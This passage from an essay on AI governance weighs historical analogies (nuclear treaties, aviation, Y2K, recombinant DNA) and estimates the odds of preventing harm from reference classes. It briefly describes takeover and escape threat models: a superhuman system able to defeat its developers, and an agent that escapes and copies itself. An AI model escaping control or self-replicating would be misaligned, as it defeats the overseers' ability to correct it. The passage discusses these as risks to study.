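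For now, AI's dependence on chips makes it easier to control than most software. In one of the studies in Hatz's review, Mauricio Baker argues that countries could check one another's compliance with an AI treaty about as well as they have with nuclear treaties, if they start developing the methods early and concentrate on hardware. In another, Eoghan Stafford and colleagues model a race between developers and find that closely matched rivals are especially dangerous. They also find that better safety research can increase total risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner.

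### Whether anyone could learn from the first serious failure

Yudkowsky and Soares think that learning from accidents, as aviation did, cannot work for superhuman AI. Developers can practise on weaker systems, but at some point they will run one that could defeat them if it tried. Whatever they have learned by then has to work the first time. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs however thoroughly they tested it on the ground.

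Discussing its own case studies, AI Impacts argues that the danger from nuclear power grows roughly in proportion to the number of plants, so rules that prevent most of the harm are worth having. It adds that if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, rules that work as well as those for nuclear power would not be good enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe two ways a single AI failure could be catastrophic. A very large company might put the same faulty agent in almost every consumer device, or an agent might escape and copy itself. For the first, they recommend spreading power among many systems and organisations. They class the second as misalignment, which they think ordinary defences can handle. They expect people to give AI more power only as they learn to control it, so that early failures will be small. The 2026 break-ins support this view to some extent, since developers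 survived them and tightened their safeguards. But lessons from a weak system may not apply to a stronger one, much as the long record of earlier 737s was little guide to the safety of the MAX.

The philosopher Huw Price thinks this uncertainty puts the burden of proof on the optimists. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can ignore it. He estimates that commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and suggests that this rate might be an upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could wipe out humanity.

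No one could demonstrate such a low risk for a novel hazard, so making the standard a condition for building anything would amount to a ban. Price mainly uses it to decide which warnings deserve serious study, a reasonable use. Pinker distrusts even that use, arguing in *Enlightenment Now* that a probability given to an unprecedented event is little more than a measure of how confident somebody feels, and that people are biased towards pessimism.

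Pinker's example is the Y2K bug. Many old programs stored years as two digits, and experts feared that computers would fail when 1999 became 2000. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs. Little went wrong, even in countries that had hardly prepared. This is better evidence than the clean record after Asilomar because it includes a comparison with countries that skipped the precautions. The comparison is imperfect because some of those countries used software that suppliers elsewhere had already fixed. But Y2K was a thoroughly known hazard. Programmers knew exactly what would cause the failure and when, and could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward.

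### How the choice of cases changes the answer

Authors who draw lessons for AI from history rarely choose the same cases. *Silicon Sovereigns (2025)* cites Verity Harding, who uses the space race, in vitro fertilisation and the internet, and Waqar Zaidi, who uses aviation and atomic energy. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with social media, which they think has gone differently.

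The choice of past cases can greatly change the result. In three of four areas of biology (recombinant DNA, gene drives and mirror life, but not edited embryos), people have so far prevented serious harm before it happened. They did not do so with any of five commercial technologies (steamboats, airliners, power reactors, leaded petrol and CFCs).

Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer who starts with no opinion also has a version for mixed records. After s successes in n cases, the chance that the next one succeeds is (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

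| Comparison cases | What counts as success | Successes | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Preventing serious harm from the start | 3 of 4 | 67% |
| Commercial technologies | Preventing serious harm from the start | 0 of 5 | 14% |
| All nine | Preventing serious harm from the start | 3 of 9 | 36% |
| Commercial technologies | Largely controlling the harm in the end | 4 of 5 | 71% |

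In the last row, power reactors count as a failure because Fukushima came after Chernobyl. None of these percentages can serve as a forecast for AI. Nine hand-picked cases are far too few, and it is debatable whether recombinant DNA counts as a success, since the danger was probably small.

AI has something in common with both groups, since scientists who know one another develop it and competing companies sell it. Suppose it belongs with the commercial technologies. If people could survive the first serious failure and learn from it, the relevant figure is 71 percent, and if they couldn't, it is 14 percent. Someone who is 90 percent sure that the first failure would be survivable should then expect success with a probability of

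0.9 × 0.71 + 0.1 × 0.14 ≈ 0.65.

For someone who thinks the odds of surviving it are even, the answer is about 0.43.
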